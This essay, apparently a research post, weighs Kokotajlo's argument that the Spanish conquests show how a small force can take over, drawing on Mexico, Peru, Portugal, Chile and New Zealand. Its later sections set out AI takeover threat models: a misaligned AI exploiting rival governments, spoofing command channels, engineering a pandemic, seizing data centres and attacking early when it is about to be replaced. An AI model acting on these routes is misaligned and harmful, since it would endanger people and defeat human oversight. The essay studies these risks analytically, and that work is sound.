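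In 2026, geneticists published the first smallpox DNA from burials in the Inca area. They tested bones from 13 people in northern Chile and found the virus in two. The strain had branched off from a European line, which is strong evidence that Europeans brought it. The finding doesn't establish when, because Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* dates the burials only to between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries. CIDRAP still calls the evidence on Huayna Capac's death inconclusive.

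Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. A medical comment on the history of vaccination in Colombia dates the first smallpox epidemic there to 1558, which fits poorly with the claim that the virus crossed the region in the 1520s. But an earlier outbreak could easily have left no written record. The archaeologist R. Alan Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population falling by about half in about 30 years. That decline came after Pizarro's victory, and Covey thinks forced labour, hunger and Spanish brutality caused some of it.

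Which disease killed Huayna Capac matters mainly for what we can learn from the case, since the war over the succession would have been the same and Pizarro's chances hardly different. Pizarro was lucky if the disease was local. But if the Spaniards brought it, contact with them created the opening he used, and later invaders could expect something similar.

### The argument over disease

Matthew Barnett, one of the first critics of Kokotajlo's essay, objected that it barely mentioned smallpox. He thought historians agreed that disease was the main reason for the conquests, and he cited estimates that it eventually killed 90% to 95% of the native population of the Americas. He also pointed out that Europeans had failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, while Europeans needed quinine to survive malaria.

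Kokotajlo replied, correctly, that the epidemic struck Cortés's allies too, since most people on both sides were native. Maxixcatzin was among the dead. But an epidemic that kills the same share of both sides still favours a coalition with an immune core. With 140,000 allies and 190,000 defenders, each of 1,000 Spaniards has to be worth 50 defenders under the linear law. If 30% of both the allies and the defenders die, each Spaniard has to be worth only 35.

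The deaths of leaders also affected the two sides differently. Cortés reported that many chiefs were dying and that their people asked him to choose the successors. McCaa notes that Cortés had reason to stress this, because he was trying to justify having taken over royal powers. If his report is even partly true, the epidemic let him put his own candidates in charge of allied towns while it killed the man who had united the Aztecs against him.

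Kokotajlo's second reply is that neither plague nor civil war contributed to Afonso de Albuquerque's victories around the Indian Ocean, where some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Afonso is a fair counterexample to the claim that small European forces needed an epidemic to win, although he only wanted to seize and hold ports and had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. His case is much weaker evidence that invaders can win without divisions among the defenders because, as Kokotajlo also writes, local allies were crucial to his success, and he often gained them by exploiting local conflicts.

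Kokotajlo's main argument was that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, a disparity of 10,000 to one would still have been 1,000 to one, and the Spaniards' victory would be almost as surprising. For Mexico, 90% is far too high. A loss of 20% to 32% before the siege would only lower the ratio from 10,000 to one to somewhere between 6,800 and 8,000 to one.

Barnett answered that a society that has lost 90% of its people has mostly stopped functioning. He argued that an attack from outside tends to unite people, but an epidemic comes from within, and people who don't understand contagion may blame one another. Many survivors would also have been disabled. Another participant suggested that, on Barnett's view, losing 90% of the population might destroy 99.9% of a civilisation's power. That would make the disparity only ten to one and the Spaniards' victory much less surprising.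 The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how badly an epidemic damages coordination.

There is good evidence for some of the damage smallpox did. In Spain, it was mostly a childhood disease, so healthy adults could care for the sick. In Mexico, adults and children fell ill together, and in many places nobody was left to nurse them or make bread, so some people died of hunger. Bernal Díaz recalled that the Spaniards entered Texcoco without a fight in early 1521 partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight.

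Tenochtitlan itself continued to function. It replaced its dead ruler, withstood a siege for almost three months and inflicted a serious defeat on the attackers in June. A city that had lost 99.9% of its power could not have done that. The damage was much greater in the surrounding empire, where a new ruler needed time to secure the obedience of distant towns. Kokotajlo seems to have been right that disease did not leave the Aztecs helpless, and Barnett seems to have been right that the death toll understates the effect of disease.

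They also disagreed about what other epidemics show. Kokotajlo compared the American epidemics with the Black Death, which he thought had not let small bands of adventurers take over European states, though he admitted he had not looked into it. If he is right, a catastrophic epidemic is not enough to let a small force take over. An epidemic might still have been necessary in Mexico, where, unlike in Europe, the invaders had weapons that the defenders did not know.

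Kokotajlo added his caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" partly in response to Barnett's objections. He later withdrew it, for reasons he gave in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, where he graded his own forecasts. He concluded that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and that the revolt might never have happened if the Spaniards had not massacred nobles at a festival. In Peru, he concluded, disease mattered mostly because it reduced the number of troops and started the civil war. He thought Pizarro would have had just as good a chance against a naturally smaller population that was also fighting a civil war.

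This is a reasonable argument against treating disease as the main cause. It does not justify dropping the caveat, because the caveat was about chaos in general and his answer for Peru still assumes a civil war.

### Commands from a captive

Pizarro held Atahualpa prisoner for about eight months. When the captivity began, Atahualpa had more than 400 soldiers for each Spaniard, but nobody ordered them to attack. Kokotajlo suggests that the troops near the town had been frightened by unfamiliar weapons and feared for their ruler's life. Pizarro used the time to collect a ransom and wait for reinforcements.

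Kokotajlo blames the Incas' ignorance of events in Mexico for three mistakes: letting Pizarro past their forts, walking into the ambush unarmed, and obeying Atahualpa after his capture. Yet obedience may have made sense to each commander. Atahualpa's supporters had just won a civil war in his name, and if Atahualpa died, Huascar's side might recover. Atahualpa removed that danger by having Huascar killed, but this also left the empire without the man most likely to replace Atahualpa. The civil war probably made the capture far more effective than it would have been in a settled state.

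Capturing the ruler worked less well in Mexico. Kokotajlo's belief that Cortés ruled the country through Moctezuma depends on the early date Cortés gave for the arrest, which some modern scholars doubt. Whenever the arrest happened, Tenochtitlan revolted while Moctezuma was still alive and in Spanish hands, and it soon had a new ruler. Capturing a leader stops resistance only while people still treat the captive as their leader.

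A highly centralised state is the most vulnerable to the capture of its ruler. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions pointed out that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were more fragmented, which the commenter thought made them more resilient. With no single ruler to capture, the Spaniards had to deal with each community separately. Division therefore helps an invader only if the invader can turn the factions against each other. The Aztec and Inca empires had both weaknesses, since in each, one ruler commanded many peoples who resented him.

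### How common such openings are

Kokotajlo accepted the caveat but argued that times of chaos are common. Civil wars happen fairly often, he wrote, and when there is no civil war, there is often an ordinary war. The Spaniards needed only a local faction willing to join an outsider against the dominant power.

This is plausible for empires like these two, which were recent and had conquered neighbours who remembered their independence. Hundreds of communities supplied Tenochtitlan or Cuzco with goods or labour as tribute, and others had fought to stay outside their control. Inca nobles also competed fiercely for the throne, so a later succession might have produced a civil war even without an epidemic.

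Invaders also exploited division where there was no epidemic. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal after persuading the commander of his army to change sides. But this is another successful conquest, so it shows only that division helps an invader. To learn how often defenders are divided, we would have to count the states that small forces could have attacked and see how many were divided at the time, which Kokotajlo does not do.

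Ordinary wars are also less useful to an invader than the conditions Pizarro found. Two states at war may each have a loyal population and a working chain of command, and both may prefer a truce to an alliance with a dangerous stranger. Any opening must also come when the invader can use it. Barnett argued that if an AI takeover requires a society in disarray, whatever caused the disarray may deserve more attention than the AI that exploits it.

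### Human divisions and a misaligned AI

Humanity is much more divided than an empire nominally under one ruler, since states have their own armies and the companies that build AI compete with one another. This division resembles the situation in Mexico only if some group fears a human rival more than it fears the AI, has real power to contribute and can change sides.

Governments come closest to meeting these conditions. A government that is losing a war, or expects to fall behind a rival, might give an AI system more control over weapons or intelligence. Companies have weaker reasons to side with a misaligned AI, since they want to sell a product they control. But competition could push them to deploy a misaligned AI before they understand it.

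The Tlaxcalans knew that the Spaniards had aims of their own and joined them anyway. People using a misaligned AI, by contrast, might believe it was simply following instructions. The AI would then only need people to trust it as a tool against a human rival, which is probably easier than getting them to prefer it to that rival. In this respect, present-day rivalries could be more useful to an AI than Tlaxcala's hatred of the Aztecs was to Cortés.

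People have been discussing AI takeover for years, however, whereas the Incas had not heard of the Aztecs' defeat. A shared warning gives rivals a reason to cooperate before an attack. If rival governments or companies do cooperate, that is evidence against the comparison with Mexico, especially if they continue when one side thinks it is losing. But a shared warning may not be enough, since Cuitlahuac had just shown that the Spaniards could be beaten, and his appeal to Tlaxcala still failed because the Tlaxcalans distrusted their old enemy.

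Having many governments also protects humanity, as fragmentation protected the Maya, because no one person can order every army in the world to stand down. Modern states usually have rules for replacing a captured or killed leader, which would shorten any paralysis. The nearest equivalent to holding Atahualpa might be controlling the channels through which a government sends orders, since commanders could then unknowingly obey false ones. Even that would disable one government at a time, unless several relied on the same compromised system.

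Barnett drew a different lesson from the epidemics, arguing that if disease was the main cause of the conquests, people should worry about an AI that engineers a pandemic. The AI would be immune, just as the Spaniards largely were. Kokotajlo agreed that this deserved attention and suspected that engineering a pandemic would not be very hard for an AI generally smarter than people. An AI that used this method would need skill in biology, and its edge in a fight would matter much less. But if it still depended on people to run power stations and repair computers, the pandemic would kill workers it needed. A pandemic that spread everywhere would also kill the human allies it needed under the coalition model.

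## How often small expeditions won

A list of famous conquests leaves out many small forces that had the same weapons and lost, because most Spaniards who died on failed expeditions never became famous. Kokotajlo expected this objection. His essay lists "I cherry-picked my case studies" as a wrong answer to the question of why the conquistadors won.

### Three winners from one corner of Europe

Kokotajlo thinks it cannot be a coincidence that three brilliant or lucky conquerors came from the same small region in one generation, followed by dozens of lesser ones. He accepts that history contains some conquerors like this, such as Alexander the Great. He also denies that the conquistadors failed often and succeeded rarely. He writes that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, and that the Portuguese had no region comparable to the Indian Ocean where they could have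 failed.

The clustering is good evidence that something about Spain and Portugal around 1500 mattered, but it may have been the number of attempts. Both countries had ships that could reach distant states and rulers who let adventurers try to conquer them. If 30 expeditions each had an independent 10% chance of conquering a large state, at least two would succeed about 82% of the time. The real successes were not independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés.

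Kokotajlo's point about the shortage of empires relies on counting targets instead of expeditions. By that method, an empire that beats four expeditions and falls to the fifth counts as one success and no failures. Pizarro turned back from two voyages down the Pacific coast before he conquered the Inca Empire. In the mid-1520s, a Portuguese castaway named Aleixo Garcia reportedly raided the Inca frontier with about 2,000 Guaraní warriors, withdrew, and died on the way home. Counting targets also leaves out an easy success in 1522, when the Purépecha Empire, the Aztecs' western neighbour, submitted to Cortés.

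In his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo added that Cortés and Pizarro came very close to starving, and that some attempts to conquer India had probably failed before others succeeded. A commenter in the discussion recalled reading that invaders had conquered India in 19 of 21 attempts, "or something like that". Even if the figure is right, invasions by large neighbouring armies are weak evidence of how often a few hundred men arriving by sea would succeed.

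### Expeditions with the same equipment

No systematic dataset of small European expeditions seems to exist, so nobody can give a reliable success rate. The table lists the two famous victories and some well-known failures. It is not a random sample, and most of the numbers are approximate.

| Expedition | Europeans | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | Maya of Champotón | About half killed, Córdoba fatally wounded |
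| Cortés, Mexico, 1519 to 1521 | 500 at landing, 1,000 at the final siege | Aztec Empire | Driven out in 1520, took the capital in 1521 |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527 to 1535 | 400 | Several Maya states | Withdrew |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 who marched inland | Apalachee and others | Four known survivors reached Mexico |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532 to 1533 | 168 at Cajamarca | Inca Empire | Captured the ruler, then the capital |
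| De Soto, North America, 1539 to 1543 | More than 600 | Many separate chiefdoms | De Soto died, about half his men escaped |

Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed at Champotón to collect water. The Maya attacked in daylight, killed more than 50 of his men and wounded nearly all the rest. Two years later Cortés, with many more men and with horses, beat another Maya army at Cintla. The different outcomes suggest that a few horses and a few hundred extra men mattered a great deal, though the Maya at Champotón may also have been better soldiers.

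Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the expedition Velázquez sent to arrest Cortés, marched inland in Florida, lost contact with his ships and found little food. His men ate their horses and built rafts to escape along the coast, where most drowned, starved or died of disease. Much of what historians know comes from a book by one survivor, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, who reached Mexico in 1536. If he had died too, the expedition would have left hardly any record, and other expeditions probably did go unrecorded for that reason.

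Hernando de Soto is the most useful comparison, because he had commanded horsemen under Pizarro at Cajamarca. He took over 200 horses to North America and more than three times as many men as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He also seized local rulers, as Pizarro had, but at Mabila, in present-day Alabama, a captive chief led him into an ambush. The Spaniards won that battle and killed perhaps 2,500 people, but lost much of their baggage. They wandered for another three years without finding a state they could take over. De Soto's experience, equipment and numbers were at least as good as Pizarro's, so the main difference was probably in the societies he attacked, where a captured chief could supply porters and food but could not give orders to the next chiefdom.

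The Maya wars lasted far longer. Francisco de Montejo's first campaigns failed, his son founded a lasting Spanish capital at Mérida in 1542, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697. Spain needed 170 years of intermittent war to win, so this case does not count as a quick conquest by a small force.

Kokotajlo could fairly reply that most of these expeditions never met an empire, so they were not failed attempts to conquer one. But counting only the expeditions that did meet one leaves two or three cases, all involving large tribute-taking states that had just met Europeans. These cases are evidence about an AI takeover only if modern society resembles those states in the ways that mattered to the outcome.

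### The retreat of June 1520

Cortés nearly failed too. After about eight months in Tenochtitlan, he was short of food, water and gunpowder, and he asked for a week's truce while planning to leave at night. The Aztecs had damaged the causeway bridges, so his men built a portable one. They crept through the city in the rain, but elite Aztec soldiers noticed them and raised the alarm before the Spaniards reached the causeway, which was apparently unguarded. Warriors then attacked from hundreds of canoes. Many Spaniards drowned, weighed down by the gold they were carrying.

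Estimates of the losses vary widely. Cortés reported 154 Spanish dead, but he was writing to defend his own conduct. Francisco López de Gómara, who was not there, put the figure at 450. Bernal Díaz, who took part, counted 860, including deaths at the battle of Otumba a week later. Another participant gave 1,170, which is probably more than the whole Spanish force.

If Díaz's total is right, Cortés lost more Spaniards in about a week than the 500 he had landed with. He had that many only because Velázquez had sent an army to arrest him and most of its survivors had changed sides. Without that luck, or if the Aztecs had guarded the causeway, the campaign might well have ended that week. Another European might have conquered Mexico later, but Cortés would not be an example of conquest by a small force.

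### The Portuguese test

Afonso de Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best counterexample to the view that disease explains the conquests. His enemies had immunity to European diseases, as well as guns, steel and horses. The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019) describes Portugal as the dominant power in the Indian Ocean by Albuquerque's death in December 1515, less than 18 years after Vasco da Gama first reached India.

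Afonso's attacks had mixed results. The numbers below come largely from Portuguese accounts, and those for the defenders are the least reliable.

| Target | Attackers | Defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | 460 men, six ships | 30,000 men, 400 ships | Submitted, but Afonso soon left and secured it only in 1515 |
| Calicut, January 1510 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Repulsed, Afonso wounded |
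| Goa, spring 1510 | 1,600 Portuguese and several thousand others | More than 40,000 | Taken, then lost to a relief army |
| Goa, November 1510 | 1,680 Portuguese, plus allies | 8,000 to 10,000 | Taken |
| Malacca, 1511 | 1,500 Portuguese and 800 others | 20,000 | Taken |
| Aden, 1513 | 1,700 Portuguese and 800 others | Unknown | Repulsed |

Defenders outnumbered the Portuguese by five or six to one at Goa in November 1510, and by about 13 to one at Malacca, or nine to one if Portuguese auxiliaries are counted. These ratios are much smaller than the ratio of an empire's population to a few hundred Spaniards. When a large field army arrived at Goa in the spring of 1510, Afonso had to abandon the city. The nominal ratio at Hormuz was 65 to one, but he won that battle from ships, so the number of men leaves out most of what his force could do.

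Portugal's technological advantage was also larger at sea than on land. Its early cannon fired stones weighing less than a kilogram for a couple of hundred metres, according to AramcoWorld, yet they worked well against unarmed merchant ships. *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution*, by Carvalhal, Murteira and Lee de Jesus, describes a pioneering permanent navy built around large sailing ships with cannon. Many historians have found Portugal's land forces less impressive. Most of the troops in its colonies seem to have been non-European. Portugal also used local rivalries from the start. When Pedro Álvares Cabral could not set up a warehouse in Calicut in 1500, he found willing partners in Cochin and Cananore, two of Calicut's rivals.

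Afonso's predecessor, Francisco de Almeida, won the decisive sea battle of those years, off Diu in 1509, against a fleet from Egypt and its Indian allies. Kokotajlo says in his talk that the conquests involved defeating the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles, but Egypt was not yet Ottoman. The battle is still evidence of a Portuguese edge at sea, though Almeida won it with a royal fleet rather than a band of adventurers.

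The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, their deference to strong states in Asia and Africa, and their control of seas that land-based empires cared little about. His article *Myths of military revolution* also credits local allies, but gives most weight to deference. He probably goes too far in suggesting that Portugal gained command of the sea unopposed, since it had to fight for it at Diu. His account of how Portugal used that command is more convincing.

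A port is much easier to hold than an empire, because ships can bring it food and soldiers and it needs only a short line of walls. In 1570, Bijapur besieged Portuguese Goa with as many as 100,000 men against fewer than 4,000 defenders. The garrison grew to more than 5,000 during the siege and held out for almost a year, until the besiegers gave up. These advantages did not help Portugal rule the interior. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* says that the bases Portugal took by force had belonged to small, weak states, and that it got Macao, in China, through bribery and negotiation. Portuguese India remained a handful of enclaves beside the Mughal Empire and the Deccan sultanates, according to Asian Review of Books' *Podcast with Jorge Flores*. Inland rulers could keep governing, raising armies and planning to take the ports back.

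Afonso's victories therefore show that a small force can seize valuable chokepoints without help from an epidemic. But they were not takeovers, if a takeover means control that a society can no longer reverse. An AI could do serious damage by seizing the equivalent of ports, but that would not give it control of the countries behind them.

North Africa is a harder test, because Portugal and Spain sent far more men and money there. The *Asian Review of Books* review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* calls the region a black hole for both countries. *Spain and the Military Revolution* adds that the Spaniards never really broke out of their coastal enclaves, depended on galleys from home for nearly all their supplies, and were still struggling there well into the eighteenth century. These failures undermine any claim that Iberian cunning worked everywhere. They also partly support Kokotajlo,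 since North Africans knew Spanish weapons and tactics well. If the Spaniards won where their edge was large and failed where it was small, the edge probably contributed to their victories.

### A battle decided beforehand

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested the Battle of Plassey, in 1757, as another example. Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal, a ratio of about 17 to one. But Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, and most of the opposing army stood aside. By common estimates, about 12,000 men fought for the ruler, which cuts the ratio to four to one. About two dozen of Clive's men were killed.

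It was still a gamble. Two days earlier, Clive and most of his officers had voted against attacking immediately, partly because they were unsure Mir Jafar would keep his word. Failed conspiracies of this kind are easy to miss, because if a commander turns down a bribe, there may be no battle for historians to explain.

Plassey did not settle who ruled Bengal. The East India Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, fought a much harder battle at Buxar in 1764, and received the right to collect the province's taxes only in 1765. The Company had also lost a war against the Mughal Empire in the 1680s and had to ask the emperor for a pardon. Defeats like that are left out of the histories Sharman objects to, which connect Cortés, da Gama and Plassey into one long story of Western dominance.

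### From possible to probable

The failures don't undermine Kokotajlo's weak conclusion, which requires only one conquest, even a lucky one. But an estimate of how likely a small force is to win has to include the failures. A list of victories alone doesn't give the success rate, because three victories could come from four attempts (75%) or from 60 (5%).

The failed expeditions also change the estimate of the edge required. Under Lanchester's laws, the smaller side always wins if its edge exceeds a single threshold. If luck matters too, one edge might win one time in 20, and a larger edge might be needed to win half the time. Cortés's victory shows that his edge was enough once, with the allies and accidents he had, but not that it would usually have been enough. Estimates based only on winners will therefore tend to understate the edge an AI would need for a good chance of success.

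A low chance of success per attempt is not necessarily reassuring if there are many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 20 would succeed about 64% of the time. This assumes that neither side learns from earlier attempts, but the Mapuche in Chile and the later Incas did.

### Attacking too early

An attacker's odds also depend on when it attacks. The economist James Miller argues that fear of being overtaken, which gave Cortés reason to hurry, could also push a group of AI systems to go to war with humanity before it was confident of winning.

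A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Let $p_{\text{now}}$ be an AI's chance of winning if it attacks today, $p_{\text{later}}$ its chance if it waits, and $r$ the probability that a rival takes over first. If it regards losing to a rival as no better than losing to people, it does better to attack today when

$$p_{\text{now}} > (1 - r)\,p_{\text{later}}$$

Suppose waiting would raise an AI's chance of winning to 90%, but there is an 80% risk that a rival takes over first. Waiting then gives the AI an 18% chance overall, so attacking now with a 20% chance is the better choice, even though the attack will probably fail.

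Miller adds that lightly defended data centres would be tempting early targets because an AI could seize them to gain on its rivals, but doing so would also start a war with humans. Support from some people could persuade an AI to attack sooner. The pressure to attack early would be weaker if the rival had similar aims, or if the AI could expect a tolerable future under human control. It would be stronger if the AI's developers were about to replace it, much as Cortés had little to gain by waiting once Velázquez tried to recall him.

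If Miller is right, people would probably defeat the first AI takeover attempt. But defeating an AI that attacked in a hurry would be poor evidence about whether they could defeat a more capable one that could wait. The defenders of Tenochtitlan beat Cortés in June 1520, but lost the city to him little more than a year later, when he returned with a much larger coalition.

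## How defenders learned and how fast the edge shrank

When Cortés came back to besiege Tenochtitlan in May 1521, its defenders had been fighting Spaniards for about a year and had changed their tactics. Part of an invader's edge comes from weapons and tricks the defenders have never met, and that part shrinks as they gain experience. A small force therefore has to win, or at least recruit enough allies, before the defenders work out how to fight it.

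### Stakes in the lake

Kokotajlo concluded from Prescott's histories that the Aztecs knew little about fighting at night, underestimated cannon and ships until they faced them, and did not expect horsemen to target their commanders. He thought they learned fairly quickly, but only by losing battles.

The Mexica could not stop the Spanish cavalry at Otumba in July 1520. Nine months later, at Xochimilco, they stopped a charge with long pikes, some tipped with captured Spanish swords. During the siege they put large stones in the squares so that horses could not gallop. According to testimony collected by Sahagún, warriors zigzagged instead of running straight at the cannon, and threw themselves flat when one was about to fire.

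The Aztecs found an answer to the Spanish ships within weeks. According to Bernal Díaz, they drove stakes into the lake bed, hid large canoes among the reeds and sent out a few others as bait. Two ships gave chase and ran onto the stakes. One captain died in the fight and another died of his wounds. But Cortés learned from this, and he soon hid ships of his own among the reeds and lured the Aztec canoes into a similar trap.

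The defenders' biggest success came on 30 June 1521, when they pretended to retreat, drew Cortés over a badly filled gap in a causeway, and turned on him. They captured Spaniards for sacrifice, killed eight horses, and took a ship and one or two light cannon. The city fell six weeks later. Its people had found ways to fight horses and ships, but these didn't help against hunger, smallpox or the tens of thousands of besiegers who carried the same weapons as they did. Kokotajlo thinks mastering the pike would probably have been the Aztecs' best way to stop the Spaniards. By 1521, though, pikes would have been useful mainly against the 86 or so horsemen in a very large army.

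### Flooded ground

Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had expected to be a puppet, had an unusual chance to learn Spanish methods because he spent his first years in office fighting alongside the Spaniards against Atahualpa's generals. When he rebelled in 1536, three and a half years after Cajamarca, his army seized the fortress above Cuzco, where steep slopes hampered cavalry. His men dug pits and threw *ayllos*, cords with stones at the ends that wrapped around horses' legs. His generals destroyed the Spanish relief columns by trapping them in mountain passes.

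In January 1537, Pizarro's brother Hernando attacked Manco's headquarters at Ollantaytambo with 100 Spaniards, 70 of them on horseback, and an estimated 30,000 Andean allies. Manco had a little over 20,000 men, mostly farmers with rudimentary training. They shot and threw stones from high terraces, then opened channels they had prepared and flooded the plain until the water reached the horses' girths. Some of Manco's men fought with captured swords and shields, and Manco himself rode a captured horse. The attackers fled that night.

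Ollantaytambo is better evidence of a shrinking edge than most battles in Peru, because the Spanish side lost despite having more men and all but one of the horses. But Manco had chosen the ground. His army failed at Lima, on the flat coast, and when he gathered troops for another assault on Cuzco, a Spanish patrol found them by chance and the garrison attacked by night. After a Spanish army returned from Chile in April 1537, Manco withdrew to the forests of Vilcabamba, where a small Inca state survived until 1572.

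Some countermeasures lasted only a few days. In *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru*, Pedro Pizarro, a cousin of the conqueror Francisco Pizarro, describes how Andean warriors disabled a floating bridge over the river that drains Lake Titicaca. Ten or twelve Spaniards tried to swim their horses across, got tangled in the reeds and drowned. The rest had local allies build rafts, crossed at night and surprised the defenders. They could then repair the bridge easily, because the defenders had only untied one end and let it swing to the other bank.

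### Half a century in Chile

The Mapuche, who lived in what is now southern Chile, had no emperor or capital. They first fought the Spanish in 1536 and fought them in a larger battle in 1546. The figures for their main battles come mostly from Spanish sources, with modern corrections for 1546 and 1553.

| Battle | Spaniards | Their native allies | Mapuche | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilacura, 1546 | 60 | Many | 1,500 to 2,000 | Spanish victory |
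| Tucapel, 1553 | 55 | 2,000 to 5,000 | About 10,000 | All the Spaniards killed |
| Marihueñu, 1554 | 180 | 1,400 to 2,100 | 5,000 | 84 Spaniards killed, six cannon lost |
| Quiapo, 1558 | 200 | Unknown | 7,000 to 8,000 | Spanish victory |
| Curalaba, 1598 | About 50 | 300 | 150 to 600 | Nearly all the Spaniards killed |

Lautaro, the Mapuche commander at Tucapel and Marihueñu, had worked as a captive in the stables of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. He attacked in successive waves, so that each tired the Spaniards and their horses before the next arrived. Valdivia and his whole force died at Tucapel.

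That victory alone doesn't prove that the Spanish edge had shrunk. If each Spaniard was worth 20 opponents, the lower of the kill ratios that Cortés's men claimed at Tlaxcala, then 55 Spaniards and their allies were equal to between 3,100 and 6,100 men, and under Lanchester's linear law they would have lost to 10,000 anyway. Marihueñu is stronger evidence, because the Spanish side lost badly there even though the same calculation makes it equal to at least 5,000 men, as many as the Mapuche had. But the Spaniards then won at Quiapo, even though the odds should have beaten them and the Mapuche used firearms there for the first time. Unless the Spaniards had very many allies at Quiapo, their edge seems to have varied with the terrain and the commanders.

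The lasting changes took longer. The Mapuche had several cavalry squadrons by 1568 and a regularly organised cavalry by 1585, according to Cruz (2008), *The Grand Araucanian Wars 1541-1883, in the Kingdom of Chile*, which takes the dates from the writer Ignatius Molina. Cruz says that Mapuche foot soldiers were helpless against horsemen when they stood in a line, and protected themselves by forming squares of pikemen. He writes as an admirer of the Mapuche and some of his army sizes are hard to believe, but historians agree on the general picture.

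In *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*, the political scientist Rodolfo Disi Pavlic puts more weight on a change of strategy. Mapuche warfare had been partly a ritual, with showy dress, single combat and displays of courage, and huge armies had charged the Spaniards head-on. Over the sixteenth century the Mapuche gave this up and began to attack in small squadrons, build forts, and enter Spanish ones in disguise or under loads of hay. They also planted small fields in remote valleys and switched from maize to wheat, which they could harvest before the Spaniards came to burn it. Disi Pavlic divides the war into two periods at the battle of Curalaba in 1598 and describes the first as one of resounding Spanish victories. This understates how quickly the Mapuche learned, since Lautaro had destroyed a Spanish force 45 years before that battle.

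The Mapuche won at Curalaba by surprising careless men, much as the Spanish had at Cajamarca, and not through pikes or cavalry. A Spanish soldier who wrote about it in 1614 says that the governor and more than 40 captains turned their horses loose and went to sleep without posting a sentry. About 150 Mapuche on their way to rob supply convoys found them and killed them in their tents. Later accounts put the number of attackers at 600.

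The Mapuche then rose together and destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Bío-Bío river, more than half of the colony's settlements. Native people who had worked with the Spaniards deserted them or were killed by the rebels. Spain had to fund a permanent army in Chile, whose cost rose from 82,500 pesos a year in 1600 to 293,000 in 1606. The Mapuche stayed independent until 1883, although epidemics may have killed four-fifths of them.

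### Trenches against artillery

The Māori of New Zealand had decades of practice with guns before they fought the British army. Te Ruki Kawiti, a chief of the Ngāpuhi people, was at a battle in 1807 or 1808 that his side lost even though it had a few muskets and its enemies had none. In 1825 he was on the winning side against the same enemies. During these wars Māori adapted their *pā*, or hill forts, to musket fire.

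War with Britain broke out in March 1845. By July, Kawiti had a fort at Ōhaeawai with trenches, underground shelters and a palisade covered in flax, which absorbed shot and hid the damage from the gunners. About 250 defenders held it against 630 British troops and 250 Māori allies. After several days of bombardment, the British stormed the fort and lost at least 40 dead and 70 wounded, while about ten defenders were killed or wounded. The earthworks had overcome the British edge and given the defenders a large one during that assault.

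Kawiti's men slipped away from Ōhaeawai a few days later, since they had never meant to hold the site. But defending this way required time to dig. In April 1864, at Gate Pā near Tauranga, Māori in similar trenches beat off a much larger British force after a heavy bombardment. In June the British caught many of the same fighters at Te Ranga before they had finished their earthworks, killed about 100 of them, and went on to win the campaign.

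### A race between conquest and learning

The time the defenders needed varied from weeks to decades, and so did the value of what they learned.

| Defenders | First contact | An answer that worked | Time needed | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs, against horses | 1519 | Pikes, April 1521 | About two years | Stopped a charge |
| Aztecs, against ships | Mid-1521 | Stakes and decoys | Weeks | Disabled two ships |
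| Incas | 1532 | Traps in passes, flooded ground | About four years | A small state until 1572 |
| Mapuche | 1536 | Attacks in waves, 1553, then cavalry and raids | 17 years, then several decades | Independence until 1883 |
| Māori, against guns | About 1807 | Trenches and shelters, 1845 | Nearly 40 years, though only months after war with Britain began | Costly British defeats |

Central Mexico fell a little over two years after Cortés landed, while the Mapuche had more than 60 years between their first battle and the rising of 1598. The Aztecs lost even though they learned faster than the Mapuche, so this contrast does not show that conquest succeeds when it is faster than learning.

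The coalition model helps to explain this. In the earlier example of 500 invaders who gain 3,000 recruits from every victory, the invaders need an edge of 10 in the first fight, 4 in the second and none after that. Suppose they start with an edge of 20 and the defenders' learning halves it every two years. The invaders then have two years from the start to win the first fight and about four and a half to win the second. If they win both, it no longer matters whether the defenders learn to stop cavalry.

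Cortés won over Tlaxcala within about five months of landing, so the defenders had only until some point in 1519 to adapt. By the time the Aztecs had pikes, they were mainly fighting other Mesoamericans. In Chile the Spaniards had native allies too, but never enough to finish the war. Disi Pavlic blames this partly on Spanish brutality toward warriors and everyone else alike, which united the Mapuche and left the Spaniards nobody to negotiate with. The Mapuche had decades to learn partly because they had no ruler to capture and could survive many defeats, so the length of the war doesn't by itself explain their success.

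News also has to reach the people who need it, and nothing the Aztecs had learned at such cost reached the Incas in time.

### When the invader keeps improving

Cortés had more men and horses in 1521 than in 1519, and he had built ships, but his swords and guns were no better. Once defenders learned to stop Spanish horses, the lesson stayed useful for generations, until the weapons changed. In 1883 the Chilean army defeated the Mapuche with repeating rifles, modern artillery, railways and the telegraph, according to Cruz.

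An AI's capability might change that much within a single conflict, but the defenders can use AI as well. Suppose the leading system's capability doubles every four months, and the defenders' systems are always four months behind. Whatever the leading system can do today, the defenders can do in four months, by which time it has doubled again. Its edge stays at a factor of two. If $L$ is the defenders' lag and $T$ is the doubling time, both in months, then

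$$\text{edge} = 2^{L/T}$$

The edge depends on the lag divided by the doubling time, so faster progress makes the same lag more dangerous. A four-month lag and a three-month doubling time would give an edge of about 2.5.

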